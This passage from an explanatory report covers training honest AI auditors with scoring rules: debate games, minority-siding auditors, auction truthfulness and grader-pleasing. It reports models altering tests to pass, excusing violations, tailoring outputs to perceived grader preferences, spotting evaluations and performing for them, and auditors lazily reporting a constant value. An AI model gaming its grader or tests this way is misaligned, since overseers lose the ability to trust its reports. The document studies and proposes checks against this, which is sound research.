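3. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue, ideally one on which it thinks the estimator is badly wrong, and splits it again.
4. When a claim is simple enough, an oracle decides whether it is true. In the experiment, the oracle was a stronger commercial model, queried several times with a majority vote.

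In theory, a prover that makes correct claims and splits them properly receives a positive reward on average, while one that makes false claims receives a negative reward on average if the estimator is calibrated.

Both agents started as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and trained for up to 100 rounds. Each round trained the estimator directly on its Brier penalty, and every fifth round also updated the prover by reinforcement learning. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier penalty fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete just 120 rounds.

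Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how gradient-based training works. They argue that this problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They write that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover had at most about 20 updates in the main run and barely changed. Neither agent came near the equilibrium, so the experiment can't show how the agents would behave there.

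The estimator's training data may also have been poor. The oracle's decision on the last claim determined the labels for the claims above it, but the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they came from. When labels are unrelated to the claims, an estimator scores best by always reporting the fraction of labels that are "true". In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's reports were all near 0.5, which could have been close to the best it could do under the Brier score.

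A model with 1 billion parameters also has trouble following a passage of several thousand words, however it is rewarded. The 8-billion-parameter run is slightly more informative, but it used the same unreliable labels. Damani and colleagues' model was similar in size and learned from a similar Brier penalty when it had exact answers and a fixed set of questions. The debate's failure is therefore weak evidence about current frontier models, which can read long records much more reliably. But it shows that small models can fail to learn the honest strategy even when researchers design the rewards to match a theory that favours it.

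### Learning to side with the minority

A firm can also train an auditor without scoring probabilities. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which settles disagreements between agents that have tried to solve the same problem. It merges their reasoning into a tree, in which agents share a path as long as they agree. Where the paths split, the auditor compares the next few steps and chooses a branch.

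The researchers trained the auditor only on cases where most of the agents were wrong and a minority was right. From each case, they made two judgments, one for the correct branch and one for the majority's branch, and trained the auditor to prefer the first. The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer on two sets of mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues give the ordinary judge's score on school problems where the minority was right as 6.7%. This is apparently a misprint, since they also write that AgentAuditor did about 9 points better, which puts the judge at about 56%.

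| Method | School problems, majority right | School problems, minority right | Competition problems, majority right | Competition problems, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary model judge | 89.6% | about 56% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

During training, the auditor could see how many agents supported each branch, so always choosing the less popular one would have been right every time. Its results on cases where the majority was right show that it didn't learn this shortcut. Its overall accuracy was 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points higher than that of majority voting. The special training cases explain roughly a third to a half of this advantage, since they raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points compared with ordinary preference training of the same auditor.

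In a firm with several auditors, this training could counteract their habit of following false alarms raised by other agents. It doesn't teach an auditor to report accurate probabilities, because the training objective doesn't score the confidence that AgentAuditor states in each choice. The system uses that confidence to decide whether to explore more branches.

### Truthful bids without training

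*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether untrained models follow a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. In its auction, the highest of three bidders wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it can't do better than bid what the item is worth to it. In 30 trials, Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value of 90. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with winning bids between 75 and 100. Under both models, the bidder who valued the item most won every time.

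Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that whether a mechanism produces honest behaviour depends on the model, but the inexact bids are weak evidence of dishonesty. If the second bidder bid its true value of 65, any bid between 75 and 100 won the item at the same price, so the weaker model lost nothing by bidding inexactly. Its single bids often missed the true value by several points, but the overbids and underbids nearly cancelled out, and the average shortfall was only 0.93. A strictly proper score is a tougher test because every misreport lowers the expected payment. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, models usually chose the best-paying report when a tool showed them what each report would earn.

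### Learning to please the grader

If training brings the auditor close to the highest possible reward, its reports predict the outcome the firm records, so they understate any faults that the hidden tests miss. If a language model supplies the outcomes and tends to excuse violations in internal systems, as Claude models often did in Apollo Research's study, the auditor gets a higher reward by excusing them too.

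An auditor that tries to satisfy the grader would also change its reports as soon as it believed the grader had changed, unlike an auditor whose behavior reward has only shaped. Højmark and colleagues' experiment with broken promises showed that this sensitivity grew during the training of OpenAI's o3 model. They also tested for it using harmless choices of coding style. They gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about which style the grader preferred, such as single or double quotation marks, and attributed the opposite preference to users, OpenAI's leadership or European law.

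Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the grader's influence increased during training. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become better at following any stated preference.

Models that had learned to cheat were even more sensitive to beliefs about what the grader preferred. Redwood Research had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks until it learned to alter the tests. Reversing the beliefs about the grader's preference changed how often the original model used a certain coding style by 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding changes were only 2 and 15 points. The documents that instilled these beliefs never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader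 than how to alter them.

These experiments tested models that write code, not auditors, and the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may show no effect only because it didn't recall the new beliefs at the right moment. But their method would suit an auditor. A firm could train one copy on documents in which the grader punishes false alarms most heavily, and another on documents in which it punishes missed faults most heavily. Each set of documents would say that the firm itself cares most about the other kind of error. If the copies' reports on the same changes followed the grader's penalties rather than the firm's stated wishes, the firm would have evidence that the auditor was reporting what it expected to be rewarded for.

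Only describing the grader in a prompt would be a weaker test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models recognised such a description as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted to see.

A simpler check can show whether the auditor is learning to predict the hidden tests' mistakes, although it can't show why. Each month, the firm has engineers examine a small random sample of changes, and it never uses their verdicts in training. If the auditor's score against the hidden tests rises while its score against the engineers' verdicts falls, it is learning to predict the tests' mistakes.

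### Finding out what went wrong

If the firm's auditor still reports 0.10 on every change after training, the cause could lie in the mechanism, the optimisation or the measurement.

| Cause | What has happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reporting 0.10 every time earns more than careful auditing | Calculate what a set of careful audits would have earned |
| Optimisation | Careful auditing would earn more, but training didn't find it | Train the auditor on examples of careful audits, then resume the reward |
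| Measurement | The recorded outcomes or reports are wrong | Repeat some tests, have an engineer examine a sample and read the raw reports |

The careful auditor in the earlier example scores 0.0225 more per change than the one that always reports 0.10. If the training reward also deducts 0.03 per change for the computing time that careful reading takes, careful reading lowers the auditor's total reward, and longer training will only make the auditor skip it more consistently. The firm has to change the reward. If the deduction is only 0.01, careful reading still raises the total reward, so if the auditor still skips it, the firm should look for a problem in the training. An auditor that never tries careful reading can't discover that it scores higher, so a few examples of careful reading may help.

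Errors in measuring outcomes can make a sound payment mechanism look faulty. If a bug in the test system assigned the 100 "fault" results to changes at random, the careful auditor's reports would score about 0.888 on average and the constant report 0.910. The firm might then wrongly conclude that the Brier score rewards laziness.

The recorded reports can also be wrong. In the first run of their auction with Llama 4 Scout, Albayaydh and Zhao measured bidding as less truthful than it was because their program read the first number in each response as the bid. The model had often numbered the steps of its reasoning and given its actual bid last. The firm should therefore first check that its records of reports and outcomes are right, because otherwise it can't tell which reports earn the most.
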